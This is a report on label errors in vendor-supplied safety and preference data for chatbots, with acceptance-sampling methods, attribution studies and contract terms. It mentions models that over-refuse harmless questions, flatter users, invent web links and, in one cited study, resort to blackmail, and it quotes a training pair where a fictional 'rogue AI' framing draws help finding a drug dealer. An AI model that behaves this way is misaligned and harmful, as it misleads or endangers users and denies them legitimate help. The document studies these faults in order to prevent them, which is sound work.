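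More accurate raters would not have prevented this, because a plain refusal really is harmless. The data lacked examples whose wording suggested a different label from their content. Aegis2 added 5,200 synthetic safe answers that went beyond refusal, for instance by explaining a danger or offering other help, which makes refusal wording a less reliable sign of safety.

The link to the labels is still partly circumstantial, because the Aegis2 classifiers differ from the others in more than their data. Feng and colleagues also did not retrain one classifier on balanced and unbalanced versions of the same dataset. They did lower the average loss in seven classifiers from 16.4% to 3.4% without new labels, by suppressing a few internal components, and this barely affected the classifiers' ordinary performance. A laboratory buying new data could instead order some answers that apologise and then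 comply, along with safe answers that contain no apology.

### From fault to symptom

The same kind of fault can affect the chatbot itself. The pairings below are likely, but a symptom can have more than one cause.

| Symptom | Faults that could produce it | A test that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | A rule against any mention of a danger; refusals copied from a chatbot | Harmless questions that sound dangerous |
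| Missed harms | Raters who mark everything safe or stop reading early; raters who dislike refusals | Harmful requests in several settings and lengths |
| Uneven treatment of groups | Data that mentions some groups mainly in attacks; a weak language slice | The same request with only the group or language changed |
| Flattery | Raters who favour answers that agree with the user | The same question with the user's stated opinion reversed |

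The table has no row for random clicking because it weakens everything the model learns from the labels. The models trained on HH-RLHF refused harmless prompts about some groups far more often than about others.

Raters' dislike of refusals is well documented. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used software to find recurring differences between paired answers, then estimated how each difference affected which answer won, after allowing for length. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote for the better of two answers, refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. A laboratory that mixes the two datasets trains its model on contradictory preferences. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data, a reward model trained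 on the relabelled data scored 37% higher on safety and no worse overall. LMArena's voters are volunteers with no safety guidelines, but paid raters whose guidelines don't say when to refuse could easily vote the same way.

Flattery can be harder to find because it may appear on only one subject. Goodfire trained models on Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs, and standard tests showed almost no overall change in flattery. But the trained model praised users who offered profound-sounding nonsense about physics, while the earlier version had replied neutrally.

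### Tracing a symptom back to the data

A laboratory can look for the cause of a problem by removing suspect data, retraining, and checking whether it goes away. It should first compare the versions of the model saved before and after each stage of training to see when the problem appeared. If over-refusal appears only after preference training, the laboratory should test the preference data before the demonstrations.

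The next step is to rank the training rows by how likely they are to have caused the change. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied OLMo 2 7B. During DPO, this open model had become more willing to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers collected prompts that the model had refused before DPO and answered afterwards. For each prompt, they subtracted the model's internal activity on the old reply from its activity on the new one. They did the same subtraction for the chosen and rejected answers in each of 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely the two differences matched.

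The top-ranked pairs had harmful or explicit prompts with a chosen answer that complied and a rejected one that refused. The researchers changed the data in three ways and repeated DPO from the same starting point:

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap "chosen" and "rejected" in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all answers from four of the 20 source models | 84% |

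Removing the pairs did not increase over-refusal or harm mathematics. Swapping the labels worked better but slightly lowered the mathematics score. The ranking cost about $30 to compute, compared with $500 for having a language model judge every pair. The bottom of the list also included chosen answers that wrongly refused, such as one that would not write a scene with a crossdressing character and another that would not criticise a children's television programme. Deleting only the harmful pairs would leave these mistakes in place.

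Deleting the examples that seem to cause a habit doesn't always remove the habit. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, trained a version of OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 demonstrations and tried to remove seven habits, including excessive bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid. They deleted the 10% of examples that looked most responsible, and later 25%, then compared the results with deleting the same number at random. Only refusal clearly responded to the targeted deletion. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents paired "valid" with words such as "feelings", yet deleting a tenth of the dataset did not make the model tell users any less often that their feelings are valid.

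Their best guess is that the model had already learned most of these habits in earlier training, and that almost any assistant data brings them out. Consistent with this, training on coding problems alone also produced several of the habits. By contrast, when they planted a separate block of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, a language model found nearly all of them, and removing them eliminated the bad behaviour. A distinct block of bad vendor data might be equally easy to remove, but a mild preference for flattery spread across the dataset probably wouldn't be.

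Correcting answers in the training data can remove an unwanted behaviour even when deleting those examples does not. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that, for some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with ones from a different model removed unwanted behaviours, including blackmail, but dropping the prompts did not.

Records from the vendor make it much easier to find the faulty labels. Suppose a model refuses 4% of ordinary questions about cleaning products before preference training and 22% afterwards. The laboratory finds that 3,000 of the chemical pairs came from raters using version 3 of the guidelines. It retrains once without those pairs and once without 3,000 chemical pairs chosen at random from all versions. If refusals fall to 7% in the first case and stay at 21% in the second, version 3 is almost certainly the cause. The laboratory should repeat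 both runs, since retrained models also vary by chance. It should then have the 3,000 pairs relabelled rather than delete them, because some of the labels are correct. Finally, it should test the new model on dangerous requests as well as harmless ones.

### Vendor errors in deployed models

Nobody appears to have published proof that a vendor's labelling error caused unsafe behaviour in a deployed model. OpenAI's account of raters who favoured a US suicide hotline number is about an experiment, and the suggested link between spam at Scale AI and mistakes in Google's search summaries is a guess.

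The closest public case involves Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, the research institute that also made Dolci. Ai2 (2026) confirms that preference training improved the model's general abilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, including those set in a fictional story. Goodfire traced part of the change to Dolci pairs in which the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. In one pair, a user asks a "rogue AI" in a fictional world to find a dealer who will deliver a substance in discreet packaging, and the chosen answer complies. Changing the data or the training prevented the loss of safety and kept most of the general improvement.

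Other faults were harder to repair. After training on Dolci, models offered more web links on sensitive topics, and almost all were invented. Goodfire's changes reduced both these links and the flattery about physics but did not eliminate either. Goodfire sells software for this kind of work, so it has a financial interest in the results, but the data and models are public and others can repeat the tests.

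The case shows that faulty preference pairs can weaken a released model's safeguards even when the developers were trying to improve the model, though it did not involve a vendor's raters. Ai2 could publish it because it releases its preference data and intermediate models. A laboratory that buys private data would have to investigate its own model, identify the vendor's rows and choose to publish a result that could embarrass both companies. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that such errors are rare.

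## Testing a delivery before accepting it

A laboratory that finds a fault after training has to trace it, repair the data and train again. Testing each batch on arrival, before paying for it, is cheaper. The laboratory first agrees with the vendor on what counts as a fault and how many faults are tolerable, and tests the definition in a pilot. It then draws a random sample from each batch, has trusted staff relabel the sample without seeing the vendor's labels, and either accepts the batch or sends it back.

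### Defining a fault

The buyer and vendor should agree on what counts as a fault before work starts, because afterwards each has a financial stake in the definition. For harm labels, a fault could be a label that contradicts a numbered rule in the current guidelines. The reviewer then has to name the rule, and the vendor isn't blamed for cases that the guidelines leave open. For preference pairs, choosing an answer with a dangerous false claim over a correct one is a fault, but preferring the shorter of two good answers is not.

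The contract can allow several minor faults in a sample but no serious ones. For example, giving the label "safe" to instructions for gassing a flat is a serious fault, while grading them "medium" instead of "high" is a minor one.

In the pilot, the vendor's raters and the laboratory's reviewers label the same few hundred items. If the reviewers can't agree among themselves on what counts as a fault, the definition isn't ready.

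The laboratory should draw each sample itself, after delivery, because a vendor that knows which rows will be inspected can improve just those rows. It should also sample whole red-team dialogues. It learns much less from a hundred turns from ten dialogues than from a hundred dialogues, since a rater who misunderstood the task probably did so throughout the dialogue.

Relabelling needs skilled people, who may not want to do it. Stan (2026), in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, reports an open revolt in a unit of 6,500 people after Meta drafted elite engineers to label data.

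### Inspecting 100 items

Acceptance sampling means accepting or rejecting a whole batch based on the number of faults in a random sample. The US military used it to check equipment on delivery. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024), based on work done at Apple, adapts it to labelled data. The buyer chooses a fault rate at which a batch should nearly always pass and a higher rate at which it should nearly always fail. It also sets the risks it will tolerate of rejecting a good batch and of accepting a bad one. These four numbers determine the smallest adequate sample and the largest number of faults allowed in it.

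A simple plan is to inspect 100 items and accept the batch if at most two are faulty. If a share p of a large batch is faulty, the chance that it passes is

(1 − p)^100 + 100p(1 − p)^99 + 4,950p²(1 − p)^98,

where the terms are the chances of finding no faults, one fault and two faults.

| Faulty items in the batch | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 2% | 68% |
| 3% | 42% |
| 5% | 12% |
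| 10% | 0.2% |

The plan distinguishes batches with 1% faults from batches with 5% fairly well, but a batch with 3% faults has a close to even chance of being accepted. Klie and colleagues call the range between the two chosen rates the indifference zone, and assume that quality there is just good enough. A laboratory that can't tolerate 3% faults needs a bigger sample.

These risks add up over a contract. Over six batches, a good vendor with 1% faults has a 39% chance of at least one rejection, and a poor vendor with 5% faults has a 53% chance of having at least one batch accepted. Resubmission is a bigger problem. If a vendor can resubmit a rejected batch unchanged and have a new sample drawn, a batch with 3% faults has an 80% chance of passing within three tries. A resubmitted batch should therefore come with a list of the rows that changed and be tested with a larger sample.

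The test is useful for deciding whether to accept a batch, but it measures the error rate only very roughly. For a batch of 1,000 with a true error rate of 5%, Klie and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way from a sample of 100, and 2.75 points from a sample of 200. A vendor that passes with two faults in a sample of 100 therefore has too little evidence to advertise 98% accuracy.

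### Stopping early

In sequential sampling, inspectors check one item at a time and stop once the evidence is strong enough, so they don't always need to check the whole sample. Klie and colleagues found that this can cut the average number of inspections by up to 50%. That saving is relative to estimating the error rate with a confidence interval, so it doesn't mean that 50 items can always replace the 100 in the plan above.

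The calculation divides the probability of the results at a 5% fault rate by their probability at a 1% rate. Each sound item multiplies this ratio by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and each fault multiplies it by 5. With roughly the same risks as the 100-item plan, the inspector accepts the batch when the ratio falls below about 0.13 and rejects it when the ratio rises above about 11. The inspector can therefore accept the batch if the first 50 items are all sound, or reject it if two of the first 21 are faulty. If the ratio has crossed neither threshold by item 100, the inspector stops and applies the original limit of two faults.

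If 1% of a batch is faulty, the first 50 items inspected will all be sound about 60% of the time, so inspectors would often finish good batches in half the time. The time saved is smaller for borderline batches. Klie and colleagues ran simulations on a set of film reviews in which 2% of the labels were wrong. When the aim was to accept 2% errors and reject 5%, sequential sampling needed 155 inspections on average, compared with 305 for a fixed sample. When the limits were 1% and 3%, the reviews' error rate fell between them, in the indifference zone, and sequential sampling needed 462 inspections on average, compared with 682.

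### When the reviewers disagree

All of this assumes the reviewers can recognise a fault. If two reviewers each independently misjudge about 5% of items, they will disagree on about 10%. A rater who made no mistakes would still differ from a single reviewer on about five items in 100, so the 100-item plan would reject that rater's batch about nine times in ten.

One solution is to have two reviewers label every sampled item and count a fault only if both disagree with the vendor's label. With the same reviewers, false faults fall to about 0.3% of items. Only one reviewer would disagree with the vendor on about one real fault in ten, so a third reviewer should decide when the first two disagree with each other.

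The guidelines will still leave some items without an answer. The laboratory should count these separately and leave them out of the vendor's score, but it shouldn't delete them, because nearly half of the answers finally ruled harmful in DisaBench had been disputed. If more than about a tenth of the sample is unresolvable, the guidelines need revising before anyone can fairly judge the batch.

Preference pairs are harder because careful people can legitimately choose differently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who judges a share η of pairs carefully and clicks at random on the rest. The chance that this rater agrees with an expert is

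(1 + cη) / 2,

where c measures how clear the pairs are. It is 0 if people split evenly on every pair and 1 if everybody would choose the same answer. This table applies their model to a fully careful rater and to one who clicks at random on a fifth of pairs:

| Comparison | Fully careful | Random on a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| With an expert, on pairs where 70% of people prefer the same answer | 58.0% | 56.4% |
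| With an expert, on pairs where 95% do | 90.5% | 82.4% |
| With the rater's own second label, if careful raters repeat 95% of their labels | 95.0% | 86.0% |

An expert can barely tell the two raters apart on close pairs. For three public datasets, Liu and colleagues estimate that even an ideal expert check needs 100 to 500 labels per rater. If each rater produces 1,000 labels a week, that is 10 to 50 percent of a week's work, and the laboratory could have the experts do the labelling instead. It is more practical to run the acceptance test on clear pairs and have raters label some of the other pairs twice.

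The third row may be too optimistic for harm labels, since raters in an earlier experiment repeated only 74.4% of their labels on disputed texts. If careful raters are no more consistent than that, the gap in the third row shrinks from nine percentage points to about five, which is still better than the expert check on close pairs. But repeated labels won't expose someone who copies a chatbot, because the chatbot will usually give the same answer twice.

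### Sampling by category

If a category makes up 2% of a batch, a random sample of 100 items contains two items from it on average, and none about 13% of the time (0.98^100). Suppose the category is household chemicals and 60% of its labels are reversed, as in the earlier example. If all the other labels are correct, only 1.2% of the batch is wrong, and it passes the test 88% of the time. It would pass 68% of the time even if every chemical label were reversed. Taking a larger sample from the whole batch would be an expensive way to find such an error.

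A better method is to draw a separate sample from each important category and apply the limit to each. In a batch of 20,000, the chemical category has 400 items. Inspecting 100 of them is a slightly stricter test than in the earlier table, because the sample is a quarter of the category. If 5% of the 400 are faulty, the category passes about 9% of the time instead of 12%. Klie and colleagues' software calculates these exact chances, which matter when the sample is more than about a tenth of the items.

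If two reviewers each spend seven minutes on an item at $50 an hour, a 100-item sample costs about $1,200 per batch, or $7,000 over six batches. Separate samples for ten categories would cost $70,000, which is 14% of a $500,000 contract. One general sample and separate samples for the three most dangerous categories would cost about $28,000. The laboratory could rotate through the remaining categories from week to week.

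To estimate the overall fault rate, the laboratory has to weight each sample's rate by that group's share of the batch. Suppose chemical items make up 2% of the batch, and the laboratory finds 30 faults among 100 of them and one among 100 other items. The estimate is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1% ≈ 1.6%, whereas pooling the two samples would give 15.5%. *ES-Trace* (2026), a study of how developers disclose the sourcing of their data, uses the same kind of weighting for a sample of 230 human judgements.

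A pass mark can also hide poor work in one category if it covers several categories together. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) put ten items with nearly certain answers into each set of 50, with one set for every combination of language and category. Scoring each set separately could reveal a weak category, but the 95% pass mark applied to each language as a whole. With ten categories, a rater could miss four of the ten test items in one category and still pass.

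### Screening labels with software

Software can check every label in a delivery. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents Docta, a tool based on the idea that similar texts should usually have the same correct label. Docta converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the texts with the closest numbers. For example, it flags an answer saying that nobody can legally hack Amazon for free books if that answer is labelled "unsafe" and its neighbours are all labelled "safe".

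The same idea can be used to estimate the error rate without any labels known to be correct. If neighbours share a true label and each recorded label independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, two neighbours will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so 18% disagreement implies a 10% error rate. The full method compares three neighbours at a time to estimate separately how often safe items are labelled "unsafe" and the reverse. It then flags about the estimated number of wrong labels, starting with those that fit their neighbours worst.

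Zhu and colleagues ran it on 11 datasets and flagged an average of 6.16% of labels. Seven of the 11 were different labels for one collection of online comments, with 2.2% to 5.7% flagged. The conversation data gave these results:

| Dataset | Labels flagged |
|---|---|
| PKU BeaverTails | 7.0% |
| PKU SafeRLHF | 4.5% |
| Anthropic red-team dialogues | 12.4% |
| Anthropic harmlessness data, pairs split up | 15.1% |
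| Anthropic harmlessness data, whole pairs | 5.4% |

Much of the 15.1% comes from how the researchers processed the data rather than from rater error. They split each pair and labelled the less harmful conversation "harmless", although both could be harmful. When they kept the pairs whole, the figure fell to 5.4%. The red-team figure is probably inflated for a similar reason, because they cut long dialogues into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole dialogue. One exchange flagged as an error is an assistant asking "What exactly do you need help with?", which is harmless by itself.

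The results also depend heavily on the set-up. In Docta's documentation, the tool flags about 28% of the harmlessness data and 8% of the red-team dialogues. Only 484 of the 11,959 flagged harmlessness pairs, about 1% of the dataset, were reversed. A laboratory shouldn't reject a delivery because a tool like this reports 15% errors.

People had not checked all of these flags, and in other studies many flags were wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), human checkers confirmed errors in 51% of the labels an algorithm had flagged. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), language models flagged 39.4% of the labels in a dataset about summaries, but experts put the error rate at 16.9%.

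Consistent mistakes are harder for such tools to catch. If raters marked nearly every warning about ammonia "harmful", the wrong labels would match their neighbours, so the tool would miss them and might flag the few correct ones instead. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found this problem with a related method, which flags labels that a trained model rates as improbable. Errors in RVL-CDIP's 400,000 document labels were frequent and followed a pattern, so the model learned the pattern and gave the wrong labels high probability. The researchers had to review documents by hand to find the true error rate.

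Screening is still an easy way to find extra items for reviewers to read, but the decision on the batch should be based on the random samples.

### Training on the batch as a test

A laboratory can also train two small models, one with the new batch and one without it, and compare them. The comparison can reveal faults that are hard to see in individual rows, such as a preference for long answers.

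Training a small model on the delivered data can also show that the labels carry almost no information. When Zhu and colleagues trained two small models, BERT and GPT-2, on the split Anthropic data, the models predicted test-set labels with 49.7% and 50.3% accuracy, about the same as guessing. After the researchers corrected flagged labels, accuracy rose to 68.8% and 65.8%. A buyer who saw accuracy near 50% would know to stop and check how the labels were made.

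Good accuracy doesn't prove that the labels are sound. If the test items come from the same delivery, they contain the same consistent mistakes, and a model that has learned those mistakes will score well. Cleaning the test labels can also exaggerate the improvement. Cleaning both the training and test labels raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 model trained on whole pairs from 63.7% to 70.3%. On test pairs where the original and cleaned labels agreed, accuracy rose only from 70.2% to 72.2%. The laboratory should test every batch on the same trusted items, which its own reviewers have labelled and the vendor has never seen.

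An overall score will miss small differences. With 500 test items and a reward model that is right about 75% of the time, the margin of error is nearly 4 percentage points, so a 2-point drop could easily be chance. A test for one category can be much smaller if the fault is severe, but the laboratory has to think of testing that category. If a reward model gets 18 of 20 preference pairs about chemicals right when trained without the batch and 8 of 20 when trained with it, it has almost certainly learned something wrong from the batch.

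Trial training is also a poor way to judge individual raters. Liu and colleagues describe the trained model's performance as a delayed and noisy measure of one rater's effort, because training mixes that rater's labels with everyone else's. A batch may fail to improve the model because the labels are poor, or because the model had already learned what they cover. In the second case the vendor did nothing wrong, so a disappointing trial should lead the buyer to inspect the batch more closely, not to refuse payment.

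### What laboratories have disclosed

To screen raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI asked applicants to flag sensitive content and rank answers, then compared their choices with those of its researchers, according to its 2022 paper. It looked for roughly 75% agreement on each task and also graded applicants' written answers to sensitive prompts. The raters it hired agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so a test that counted every disagreement as a fault and allowed only two faults per 100 comparisons would have rejected nearly all their work.

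Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 reports that the company got better results when it set aside millions of examples from outside datasets and used 27,540 better demonstrations from its own vendors. Staff also compared human-written answers with the model's on 180 examples and found the model's were often competitive. The paper also reports that data from different vendors can lead to markedly different model performance, which is a good reason to check deliveries even from an established vendor.

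NVIDIA has published more about routine inspection. For its safety dataset *Aegis2.0* (2025), project leads rechecked 15, and often 20 to 30, of every 100 items that three annotators had completed. They did this two or three times a week and sent back corrections with short explanations. Annotators had at least one full working day between batches to correct their own labels. If 5% of labels were wrong, a single check of 15 items would find no errors 46% of the time. Over 3,000 items, though, project leads would recheck 450 labels, enough to estimate that error rate to within about 2 percentage points. For its HelpSteer datasets, NVIDIA relied more on filtering out annotations that disagreed with the rest.

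Newer disclosures are not necessarily more informative. The Claude Opus 4.8 system card mentions contract standards for how vendors treat workers, but outsiders can't tell from those standards how Anthropic tests the data. Laboratories seldom publish the two most useful figures, their threshold for rejecting a batch and the share of batches they have rejected.

In 2025, TechCrunch's *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI* cited several sources who said that researchers in TBD Labs, Meta's core AI unit, considered Scale AI's data low quality and preferred working with Surge and Mercor. Meta had invested $14.3 billion in Scale that June. According to the version of the article on Villpress, a Meta spokesperson disputed that the data had quality problems.

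The claim is notable because Meta had a strong reason to want Scale's data to be good. But the sources were anonymous, and the article doesn't give an error rate, a sample or the type of data. Meta's use of the other two vendors is weak evidence for the claim, since Meta had worked with both before TBD Labs existed and laboratories commonly use several vendors. In a fair comparison, all three vendors would do the same tasks under the same guidelines, and reviewers would count the faults without knowing which vendor had done the work.

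### Rejected work and who pays for it

When a batch fails, correcting only the faults found in the sample leaves most of the errors in place. If 5% of 20,000 labels are wrong, the batch has about 1,000 faults, and a sample of 100 finds about five. The vendor has to trace the cause through rater identifiers and guideline versions, then redo all the affected rows. If it can't find a cause, it has to relabel the batch or refund the money. A refund or credit is often better for late comparisons, because they lose value as the model changes.

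A vendor can also make a batch pass by deleting data. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) describes a dataset about how long events last, with five labels per item. If agreement in a batch was below 0.6 on a scale similar to kappa, the researchers removed the rater with the lowest estimated competence and recalculated, repeating this until the batch passed. Average agreement ended at 0.68. The method is reasonable for removing careless work, but almost any batch will pass eventually, and on harm labels the first person removed may be the one who noticed a rare danger. The contract should therefore give the laboratory every individual label, including deleted ones, with the time, the guideline version and a code in place of the rater's name.

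Payment on acceptance gives the vendor a reason to check its work, but all-or-nothing payment makes the outcome for borderline quality depend largely on chance. Under the 100-item plan, a vendor with a 3% fault rate gets paid in full 42% of the time and otherwise gets nothing. Liu and colleagues used a mathematical model of a company and a rater to compare such two-level payments with ones that rise steadily with measured quality. Under both, imperfect inspection leaves the company worse off than if it could observe quality directly. Inspecting 400 items instead of 100 cuts that loss to about a quarter with steadily rising payments and to a little under half with two-level payments. The result is theoretical and concerns raters, but it suggests paying vendors on a sliding scale, perhaps with rejection for serious faults.

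Who pays for rework should depend on what caused the errors. The vendor should pay if its raters submitted spam, fabricated answers or ignored the rules. The laboratory should pay if its guidelines were unclear or changed partway through. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) argues that when more than 20% of labels are wrong, the guidelines are a more likely cause than careless raters, and gives an example of a dataset with 23.7% errors. Mass spam could produce the same error rate, so someone still has to read the faulty rows before deciding who pays.

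Whatever the cause, a vendor that loses a payment may try to recover it from its raters. The acceptance test can't justify this, because it samples too few labels to judge individual raters. If 200 raters each contributed 100 labels to a batch of 20,000, a sample of 100 would contain half a label per rater on average, and none from most raters. Docking everyone's pay would punish careful raters for other people's mistakes and give them a reason to avoid difficult items. The contract should require the vendor to pay raters on the normal schedule, before the laboratory decides whether to accept the batch, and to bear the cost of a rejection itself.
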